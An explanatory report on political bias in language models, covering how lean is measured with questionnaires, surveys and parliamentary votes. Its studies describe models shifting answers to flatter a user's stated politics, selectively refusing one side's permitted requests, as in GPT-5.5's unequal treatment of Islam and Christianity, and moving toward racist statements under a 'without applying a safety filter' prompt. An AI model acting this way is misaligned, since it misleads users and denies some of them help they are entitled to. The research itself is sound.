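# Political bias in large language models, and what it does to misinformation and news use

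## What counts as political bias in a language model

A large language model ("model" for short) is politically biased if its answers systematically favour one side of a political dispute. Developers train a model on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to answer requests. A chatbot is a product that a company builds on a model by adding instructions and often web search. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

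About 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot while deciding whom to support, according to an estimate cited by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Governments have begun to write rules about how chatbots answer political questions. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires federal agencies to put "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models. But neutrality has no widely accepted definition across disciplines, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* People also use the word "bias" for at least six different things, and a model can show one of them without the others.

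### How a chatbot produces an answer

A model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next word is and picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that starts "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could go on with "right", "around" or "back". The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers determined during training.

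In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text that developers have collected from the web, books and other sources. Some of that text is political, and deciding what to filter out also involves political judgments. OpenAI, for example, filters out hate speech, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Ceron and colleagues sampled the pretraining data of three openly documented models (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and classed an average of only 5.4% of documents as left- or right-leaning. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

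Post-training then shapes how the model answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of those models, lists three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or other models have marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Political content can come in through the examples, the preferences of whoever compares the answers, and the rules a company gives them. Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training the model towards character traits meant to keep it even-handed.

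The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. A company can change it without changing the model's weights, and so can alter a chatbot's political behaviour in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, version of 9 November) has a passage on "evenhandedness" that instructs the model to show the same willingness, effort and tone towards every politician and party. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI's system prompt for Grok instructed the model not to shy away from "politically incorrect" viewpoints as long as they were substantiated.

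The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, most of them about social issues such as abortion. Changing the system prompt evidently has a large but imprecise effect on a model's political answers.

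When web search is on, the chatbot fetches pages and the model reads them along with the question, so the choice of search terms, the search engine's ranking and the pages themselves can all bias the answer. In mid-2025, for example, Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, when answering contested questions, though its system prompt called for sources that represent all parties and did not mention Musk's views. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* recounts.

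Outsiders can see only part of this process. Anthropic's *System prompts* page includes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with search turned off, but omits the versions used with search turned on. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) got Claude to describe extra blocks of instructions, including some on search and citation, that are missing from the published text. A tester who finds a one-sided answer therefore often cannot tell which stage produced it.

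### Six meanings of bias

A model's *lean* is the side of a political scale its answers fall on when it must pick a position. Ceron and colleagues compute it for one policy at a time. They code each statement in a questionnaire +1 if agreeing with it supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it, multiply that code by the model's response (from −1, disagree, to 1, agree), and average over the statements. A result near 1 or −1 means the model takes the same side almost every time, and a result near 0 means it takes no consistent side. They call the result a "stance" and avoid the word "bias", which many readers take to imply a fault that should be corrected.

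*Slant* is one-sidedness in what a written answer includes, stresses or leaves out. An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists ways to mislead with true facts, including omission, cherry-picked examples and selective doubt about sources. The order of the clauses in a sentence can also create slant. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, compare saying that a speech "was received well" but included controversial claims with saying that it included controversial claims but was received well. A model that leans left on a questionnaire may still write a fair summary of a debate, and a model that shows no lean on a questionnaire may write a slanted one.

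*Uneven help* is a failure of even-handedness, which means giving equally good help to matching requests from opposing political sides. Detecting it requires comparing answers, such as an essay for gun control and an essay for gun rights. Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately from balance of tone, and the two scores can rank models differently. In their 2026 test, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on helpfulness (82.9% against 72.8%) but lower on tone (31.1% against 40.5%). Their helpfulness score is an imperfect measure of unevenness because it averages the quality of individual answers and ignores the gap between the sides, so a model that helped both sides equally badly would also score low.

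*Selective refusal* means declining one side's requests while answering the other side's. It deserves a separate name from uneven help because a model can also refuse both sides equally. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, repeatedly declined to answer questions in two political quizzes that Brookings gave them, which favours neither side of the quiz. The sides need not be political parties. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* notes that models from China refuse political questions more often than models from elsewhere, and in that case the sides may be a government and its critics.

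*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it attributes to the user. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, defines political sycophancy as a shift towards the user's stated political identity "while the facts and the task stay the same". Its index is the mean score across pairs of answers, where a pair scores +1 if the analysis moves towards the user's country, −1 if it moves away and 0 if it does neither. Because sycophancy has no fixed direction, a model that flatters left-wing and right-wing users equally could appear centrist on average and still mislead both groups.

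*Factual error that favours one side* is the last meaning, and the only one that a tester must check against evidence about the world. Such errors can have mundane causes. Earlier versions of Claude would deny that Donald Trump was president, because their training data covered his false claim to have won in 2020 but included too little about later events. Willison reports that Anthropic kept a correction in the system prompt until version 4.7, whose training data was recent enough to make it unnecessary. A Trump voter who saw the uncorrected error could easily have mistaken it for partisanship.

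These distinctions affect what a remedy can do. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics. They measured where each model's "neutral" text fell between its arguments for and against, and separately graded whether it treated the two sides alike. The language of the request explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model. The uneven treatment, found in 14.5% of the pairs, was concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change. It ran in the same direction for all 11 models, so switching to another company's model would not have fixed either problem.

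### Why one answer proves little

"Systematic" in the definition means that the bias forms a pattern over many answers. If a model attaches a needless warning to one in twenty political answers at random, a million answers will contain about 50,000 such warnings, some 25,000 against each side. Either side could then collect thousands of examples, even though the model doesn't systematically favor the other. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular case.

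A single fair answer is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Phan and colleagues argue that each individual choice, such as a caveat or a sceptical phrase, may be defensible, and that the bias shows only when someone compares many answers.

Repeating a question word for word accounts only for randomness in a model's answers, but models also react to wording. Ceron and colleagues tested six versions of every statement with 12 different instructions and collected 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models that took the Political Compass Test, a quiz with an economic and a social axis, in 300 different set-ups. Most of them landed on the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the result considerably. *Only a Little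 to the Left* (2025), which used 30 prompt variations and eleven models, found the same sensitivity and concluded that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models. A lean is worth taking seriously if it persists across such variations, because the result of a single run of one quiz may reflect the quiz rather than the model.

### Four cases

A user asks how high US inflation went under Joe Biden, and the model answers that consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest rise in about forty years. The answer is true and gives the user what they asked for, so it meets none of the six definitions, even though many Democrats would rather not hear it. It could become part of a slant if the model gave such figures about Democratic presidents without being asked and left out comparable ones for Republicans.

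A model can show political bias by treating a settled question as open. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, and the model gives both sides equal length and draws no conclusion, the answer is factually wrong because the evidence has settled the question. It also favours one side by presenting weak claims as if they were as strong as well-supported ones. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". A test that only counted the words given to each side would not detect it. If the model hedged like this on every settled question, regardless of which party the evidence favoured, I would call the problem one of accuracy more than of politics.

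The third user asks for a persuasive essay for a ban on assault weapons and gets one. The essay is one-sided, but the user chose the side, and most definitions allow that. OMB's memorandum exempts judgments that the user has prompted, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias only when nobody requested it. On this view the essay meets none of the six definitions, and the test is whether a request for the opposite essay gets equally good work. Phan and colleagues are stricter. They mark down a model that uncritically adopts the prompt's framing, even if it would do the same for the other side, because they think each essay then manipulates its reader. The two views differ on whether the rule should protect the user who requested the essay or the people who later read it.

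Phan and colleagues provide a real example of the fourth case. They gave GPT-5.5 the same request for criticism of Christianity and of Islam. The model wrote a critique of Christianity under ten headings. When the request was about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations. It applied this rule only to Islam, although the rule as stated covered every religion. This is selective refusal and uneven help. The pair also shows slant, because the model blamed Christianity itself in one response and extremists and governments in the other. The pair is not evidence of lean, and a single pair would be weak evidence of a pattern, although Phan and colleagues report similar asymmetries across dozens of topics.

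### Left, right and centre

That last example depends on Phan and colleagues' coding of Islam as a left-wing topic and Christianity as a right-wing one, which makes sense in American politics. In Turkey, where religious conservatives are mostly Muslim, the same two answers would seem to favour the right. Similarly, universal public health insurance is a left-wing demand in the United States, but the main parties in Britain agree on it.

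Anyone who reports that a model leans left has to say left of whom. One possible reference group is voters, whose opinions are recorded in surveys. *Only a Little to the Left*, for example, takes its questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Political parties are another. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test from February and March 2026 in which chatbots took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires that help voters compare candidates. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares a model's predicted votes with the votes parties cast. It then places models and parties on one map using a third group, the experts who rate parties' positions for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey.

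Whether a model counts as left or right can depend on what it is compared with. A model might stand to the left of the average voter but to the right of the largest centre-left party. *POW* (2025) summarises early studies that matched ChatGPT with the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands, the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain and Lula in Brazil. All of these count as left of centre in their own countries, but they disagree with one another on many issues.

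Most tests use American categories. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies of political lean as largely US-centric. OpenAI took many of its test topics from the platforms of the major US parties and began with US English. OpenAI's early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. That may well be right, but it is little evidence of where the political centre lies in those regions.

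Even within one country, two sides may be too few. Stray points out that the sides depend on the issue, and that someone must decide which positions have enough support to count. Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views are themselves a political position, so taking the midpoint does not solve the problem either.

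## What political questionnaires and voting records show

Researchers usually measure a model's political lean by giving it questions written for people or proposals written for a parliament and recording which side it picks. Of the three main instruments, the Political Compass Test compares the model with a zero point built into its own scoring, survey matching compares it with groups of voters, and voting records compare it with parties. All three place most models left of centre, but how far left is much less certain, because the instruments themselves produce some of the measured distance.

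### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, is a quiz of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

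*Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the test's scoring rule, which its makers keep secret, by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, towards neither. Each answer to a statement that counts adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social one. The economic score is noisier because it depends on fewer statements, each with a larger effect. If someone answered at random, their economic score would typically be about 2 points from its average, and their social score about 1.2 points from its average.

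In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the test ten times to each of 26 models available in late 2025. Averaged over the ten runs, 25 of the 26 models scored in the libertarian-left quarter. The table shows some of the scores, including one from an additional test of seven models.

| Model | Economic (left −, right +) | Social (libertarian −, authoritarian +) |
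|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (additional test) | +3.0 | −5.6 |

The one model outside the libertarian-left quarter was Command R, a 2024 model from Cohere. Its social score was +0.6, but this is hard to distinguish from zero because the score varied by about 0.8 points between runs. xAI's Grok 4 scored near the economic centre, and it was the only one of the same 26 models to score economically right of centre on SapplyValues, a similar quiz. Grok 4.1 Fast, also from xAI, was clearly on the economic right, but both Grok models were as libertarian as GPT-5 on the social axis.

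It is easy to read too much into these coordinates. The scoring formula sets the zero point, and there is no reason to think that an average voter in any country would score there. Some statements are so extreme that rejecting them is weak evidence of a party leaning. One claims superior qualities for "our race" and another praises one-party states. Strongly disagreeing with both moves a model towards the libertarian end, but most conservative politicians would presumably do the same. *Only a Little to the Left* objects to such loaded wording and to irrelevant statements, including one about astrology. It also notes that the test's makers have published little about how they developed the statements or whom they tested them on.

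The statements are also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 36 that a right-wing respondent would agree with and only 20 that a left-wing respondent would. A model that tends to agree would therefore score further to the right, which they take as a sign that the left-leaning scores are real. But models may well tend to disagree with statements this blunt, which would push their scores to the left.

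Even the name of the Political Compass's social axis is doubtful. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the test with two other quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values. The three economic axes correlated closely (0.91 to 0.92). The Political Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority axis of SapplyValues, but a strong one (0.72) with its axis for cultural progressivism. It did correlate with the liberty scale of 8Values (0.74), so authority evidently means different things in different quizzes. It is safer to read a model's "libertarian" score as a sign that it gives progressive answers about matters such as religion, sex and punishment, and as only weak evidence about its view of state power.

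### Matching answers to opinion surveys

Survey matching compares a model's answers with those of real respondents instead of measuring them from an arbitrary zero. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues asked language models questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults. They then compared the distribution of each model's answers with the distributions for different groups of people. The models of that time gave answers closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public.

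The comparison needs a measure of distance between two sets of answers. Counting mismatches would be too crude, because "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the least amount of shifting that would turn one set of answers into the other, where moving an answer by two options costs twice as much as moving it by one. Take an invented question with four options:

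| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The calculation starts with running totals of the shares from left to right, which are 60, 90, 100 and 100 for the model and 50, 80, 95 and 100 for the Democrats. The gaps between them are 10, 10, 5 and 0 percentage points, or 0.25 in total. Dividing by three, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, makes the largest possible distance 1 and gives a distance of 0.08. The Republicans' running totals are 10, 30, 60 and 100, so the gaps are 50, 60, 40 and 0 points, and the distance is 1.50 divided by three, or 0.50. On this question the model is much closer to the Democrats.

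Törnberg and Schimmel applied this measure in April 2026 to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, using 1,540 Pew questions from 2017 to 2021. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On many survey questions the two parties' supporters barely differ, so being closer to one party means little. On the 293 questions with the widest partisan gaps, the share rose to 75–82%.

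The same six models all leaned left on two questionnaires as well. Törnberg and Schimmel did their own scoring of the Political Compass answers, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the center at −0.42, and the other five scored between −1.10 and −1.23. On 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, scored from −1 to +1, the models ranged from −0.18 to −0.70. The study did not include an xAI model.

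In this test each model answered each question once, so its "distribution" was a single option with 100% of the answers. In the invented example, a model that answered "strongly agree" would be 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.67 from the Republicans. The test therefore shows which party's supporters a model's answer is nearer to, but not whether the model reproduces the spread of opinion within that party. Chance had little effect on the results, since the models mostly gave the same answer again when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 of the questions three more times. The age of the surveys is a bigger concern, because supporters of both parties may have changed their minds since 2021.

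### Votes on real motions

The choice of statements for a quiz or survey can tilt the result. Chen and colleagues, in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoid most of this problem by using nearly everything that a parliament voted on in a given period. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, contains 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones, with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. The researchers removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action. The model then had to vote for or against each motion, though it could also abstain on the Spanish ones.

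The simpler way to read the results is to count how often a model voted the same way as each party. The other is to place models and parties on a map built from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which has an economic left–right scale and a social scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a party's expert ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression explained 81–97% of the variation in the ratings. That is a good fit, but it is based on data from very few parties.

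In all three countries, the models' votes matched those of left-wing and green parties most often and those of the far right least often. On the Norwegian map, the models were close to Labour, the Socialist Left and the Greens. On the Spanish map, they were between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties and far from the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox. On the Dutch map, they were with the centre-left on economics, but the social scale was an exception. There they scored around 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2.

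A second experiment changed only the name of the party behind a motion and measured how the share of motions a model supported differed from when no party was named. Support fell most consistently when the mot 

ions were attributed to right-wing parties, such as the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party or Vox, and the drop was especially clear for GPT-4o mini. This result doesn't depend on where anyone puts the political centre, because the text of the motion stays the same. But the drop may not reflect bias, since a party's name carries some information about what a vaguely worded motion is for. Some models did not follow this pattern. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions from many parties, left and right, and Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party.

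The benchmark's results so far are limited by the models tested, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All are well behind the best models of 2026. Several of the small ones chose between "for" and "against" with little certainty, so their moderate positions may partly reflect that uncertainty. A model that votes "for" too often will also resemble whichever parties support the most motions, and those may be opposition parties that risk nothing by voting for a motion.

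### Forced choices

All of these tests require the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues focused their criticism on this requirement in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which tested models that are now outdated. They showed that scores on the Political Compass Test changed with small paraphrases of the prompt and with how strictly it demanded one of the listed answers. Sakhawat and colleagues used a strict prompt, which requires a code such as "SA" for "strongly agree" and forbids any explanation. Hardly anyone talks to a chatbot like that, and a model that would normally lay out both sides cannot do so. A later section covers what models write when they can answer freely.

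*Navigating the digital spectrum* also tests a format between forced choice and free response, in which the model first answers in its own words, in English, and then picks an option. If forcing a choice created the lean, answering freely first should have reduced it. In the set-ups that allow a direct comparison, the scores were about 0.7 points further left and 0.7 points more libertarian, but both differences were within the margin of error and there were only 12 such set-ups per model. Among the Qwen 3 models, reasoning before the answer moved the economic score another 0.3 points to the left on average. The model still has to pick an option, so the experiment doesn't fully answer Röttger and colleagues' objection, but it provides no evidence that forcing a choice produces the lean.

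### Wording, language and format

The 2026 studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten lead-in sentences on seven models, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". Differences between models explained at least 97% of the variation in economic scores on the Political Compass, and the lead-in explained 1% or less. *Navigating the digital spectrum* concludes that running the test once gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position.

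Differences in what each team varied explain most of the disagreement. Sakhawat and colleagues changed one polite sentence and kept the rest of the prompt the same, including the language and the answer codes. Their seven models ranged from −6.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to +3.0 (Grok 4.1 Fast) on the economic axis. With models that far apart, almost any other influence will look small as a percentage of the total variation.

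*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied much more, using 300 set-ups per model and condition that combined 14 languages with different instructions, introductions, answer codes and option orders. Option order matters because a model that always picked the first option would score zero on the economic axis but more than four points from zero on the social one, whatever the statements were. The researchers therefore ran the options and their codes in both directions and averaged the results.

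After this correction, changing the test's language still often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The shifts didn't follow an obvious cultural pattern, and Slovenian or Persian could move a score about as much as French or German. Gemma 3 12B's average economic score was −2.7, so a shift of this size would change how far left the model appears but keep it on the left.

Some instructions have larger effects, such as one introduction that asked the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models answered in their own words first, this introduction moved social scores towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model versions, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Average agreement with the statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale. An auditor who used only this introduction would report that the models were noticeably more conservative.

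Wording also affects voting tests, at least for small models. Chen and colleagues replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose", and reversed their order. Small models changed some of their votes, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The models' positions relative to the parties hardly changed.

Averages over dozens or thousands of items can hide large changes on single issues, and a left–right scale would not show which country a model supports in a dispute. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 24 mostly geopolitical issues, using rephrased questions, added arguments and translated prompts. The models kept the same stance throughout in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation had the strongest effect. In disputes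 between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. DeepSeek was the clearest outlier in the English test, taking China's side on all five questions about China while most of the other models opposed it.

### A questionnaire with better foundations

*Only a Little to the Left* tries to fix problems with the questionnaire itself. It takes its statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and uses the Political Compass for comparison. Each statement appears in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version rewritten to express the opposite political view. Apart from one prompt that asks for a number from 1 to 5, the models answer in free text, and a separate classifier labels each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

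The score is a model's net agreement with right-wing statements minus its net agreement with left-wing statements, divided by two. Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, leaving out unrelated answers. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a net agreement of 0.4 with the left. If it agrees with 20% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.3, and its score is (−0.3 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.35. A model that agrees with everything gets (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, as does one that disagrees with everything, so neither habit skews the score as it does on the lopsided Political Compass.

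The method also has weaknesses. The researchers discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier was less than 90% confident in how it had labeled them. If those were mostly hedged answers, the rest would make the models look more decided than they are. The rewritten statements are also debatable. In this set, the opposite of wanting a strong leader who can ignore parliament is wanting a democratic leader who works with it, but plenty of people on the right would agree with the second statement.

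The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. Across 88,110 answers, the models that developers had trained to follow instructions still generally leaned left. A later section discusses the contrast with untuned models. All eleven models in the study are now old, and the newest is a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so the study is more useful today for its method than for its scores.

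### How much of the lean survives

For most large models, the direction of the lean is the same across quiz statements, survey questions and parliamentary motions, and on average it persists through ordinary changes of wording and language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* provides the best evidence that the lean isn't a by-product of scoring. It counts how often a model's most likely answer to a statement points towards the libertarian left, and balances the count so that random answers, or a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, would give 50%. Gemma 3 27B reached 71% on the economic statements and 70% on the social ones, and Qwen3 32B reached 67% and 69%. Both models show a clear tendency, though close to a third of their answers pointed the other way.

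A model's exact distance from the centre depends on the test, the language and the instructions, so a figure such as −5.4 describes only one way of giving one test. A score near zero does not prove that a model is moderate. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but its count was 50% on both axes, which is what a model would get if it ignored the content of the questions.

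When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B gave milder answers but mostly stayed on the same side. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%. The share of its economic answers that were left-leaning fell only from 71% to 64%, and the libertarian share of its social answers hardly changed.

It is also unclear what a questionnaire score predicts about other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles. A model's economic score on the Political Compass did not predict how badly it misjudged articles from right-leaning outlets. A test of only 26 models should have revealed a strong link but could easily have missed a weak one.

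The Grok models are an exception to the economic lean, and the Dutch voting results raise some doubt about the social lean, at least for older and smaller models. The lean can also reverse when the prompt suggests a conservative user. When the user in Törnberg and Schimmel's prompts identified as a conservative Republican, all six models gave answers closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' on most of the partisan survey questions.

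## How answers change with who seems to be asking

Studies from 2026 agree that political sycophancy can change which side a model takes. It is less clear whether sycophancy also explains the left lean that models show when they know nothing about the user.

### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel ran their test in two phases. The first gave no information about the asker and produced the baseline scores in the previous section. For the second, they kept both quizzes and the 500 Pew questions with the widest partisan gaps. They added a sentence before each question but left the questions and answer options unchanged. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced the identity with "a progressive Democrat". The two phases produced 30,990 responses from six models.

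| Stated identity of the asker | Pew questions on which models were closer to Democrats (range over six models) | How often models thought the asker wanted the Democratic option (average, 30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 moved furthest for the conservative asker, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre. GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50 on the scale from −2 to +2.

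As a control, some prompts introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI systems. This changed no model's share by more than five points, and the changes had no consistent direction, so the large shifts were not a reaction to introductions in general. Askers from a progressive and a conservative think tank produced a weaker version of the pattern seen with the two partisans.

A model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, rather than as a description of the user. But studies that describe the user in other ways find shifts in the same direction. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put a short biography of the user before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. Changing the user from liberal to conservative moved the answers by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude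 Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. A Brazilian study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models in Portuguese on 56 pairs of opposing statements, and all 21 moved towards the user's declared side.

### Who the models think is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that even a prompt with no introduction implies a particular asker. To test this, they had each model pick the option the asker wanted to hear for each of the 30 most partisan questions, and then give its own answer. When the prompt stated no identity, the models picked the Democratic option as the asker's preference 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker in their own words. Of the 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher,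 pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. If this interpretation is right, an audit partly measures how a model responds to an implied left-leaning academic.

These self-reports are weak evidence about what causes the lean. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the computation that produced the behaviour. A model with a fixed left lean might also predict that the asker wants whatever answer the model treats as right, which would produce the same 75%. The models also rated the default asker's politics at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

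Telling models that the asker is a researcher also doesn't show whether their political lean is a response to who seems to be asking. If models already infer that an unidentified asker is a researcher, telling them so should change little either way.

A better test is to name an asker who is neither an academic nor a partisan, as Törnberg and Schimmel did with the same 30 questions. When the asker was identified as an "ordinary American" or a retiree, the answers moved about 0.03 away from Democrats' answers on the 0-to-1 Wasserstein scale. They moved 0.01 closer for a student and 0.47 away for a conservative Republican. If the default lean were mostly an accommodation to a liberal researcher, identifying the asker as an ordinary American should have reduced it much more. GPT-5's answers shifted more than average for the ordinary American, by 0.14, but they were still much closer to Democrats'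 answers than those it gave the conservative. The models might also be tailoring left-leaning answers to ordinary Americans, but then the lean would have little to do with academics or audits.

### What the correlation of 0.80 can show

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the further left a model started, the further right it moved for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. They argue that a model with a real ideological commitment should resist a conservative cue, so this pattern points to accommodation.

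But some correlation of this kind would arise anyway. A shift is the end point minus the starting point, so the starting point is part of both quantities being compared. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that in medical trials a change score always correlates with its baseline, usually negatively. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the formula:

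cor(x, y − x) = (√k · r − 1) / √(1 + k − 2√k · r)

Here x can stand for a model's distance from Democrats' answers before the cue and y for its distance afterwards, r is their correlation, and k is the variance of y divided by the variance of x. The result is negative when models that start close to Democrats move furthest away. Törnberg and Schimmel express this pattern as +0.80.

If every model ended at the same point, k would be 0 and the correlation would be exactly −1, whatever caused the shift. The models' end points (14–43%) were actually more spread out than their starting points (70–77%), which weakens the automatic correlation but does not remove it.

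Törnberg and Schimmel give each model's distances on the 30 most partisan questions, which allows a rough check. On those questions k is about 2.1, so the correlation would be −0.57 even if the end points were unrelated to the starting points. The actual correlation is −0.83, so arithmetic could account for a good part of it but probably not all. Much of the rest comes from GPT-5, which started closest to Democrats and ended furthest from them. Without GPT-5, the correlation weakens to −0.60. Because there are only six models, the 95% confidence interval around the published correlation of 0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98.

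Törnberg and Schimmel report a rightward shift eight times the leftward one, but a ceiling also limits the leftward shift. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 70–77% of questions can raise that share by at most 23–30 points, and the progressive cue raised it by 10–17. The conservative cue could lower it by as much as 70–77 points and lowered it by 28–62. As a share of the room available, the two effects look about equally strong. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling would produce their correlations. They use the correlations mainly to argue that models aren't resisting conservative users, a narrower claim that the data support.

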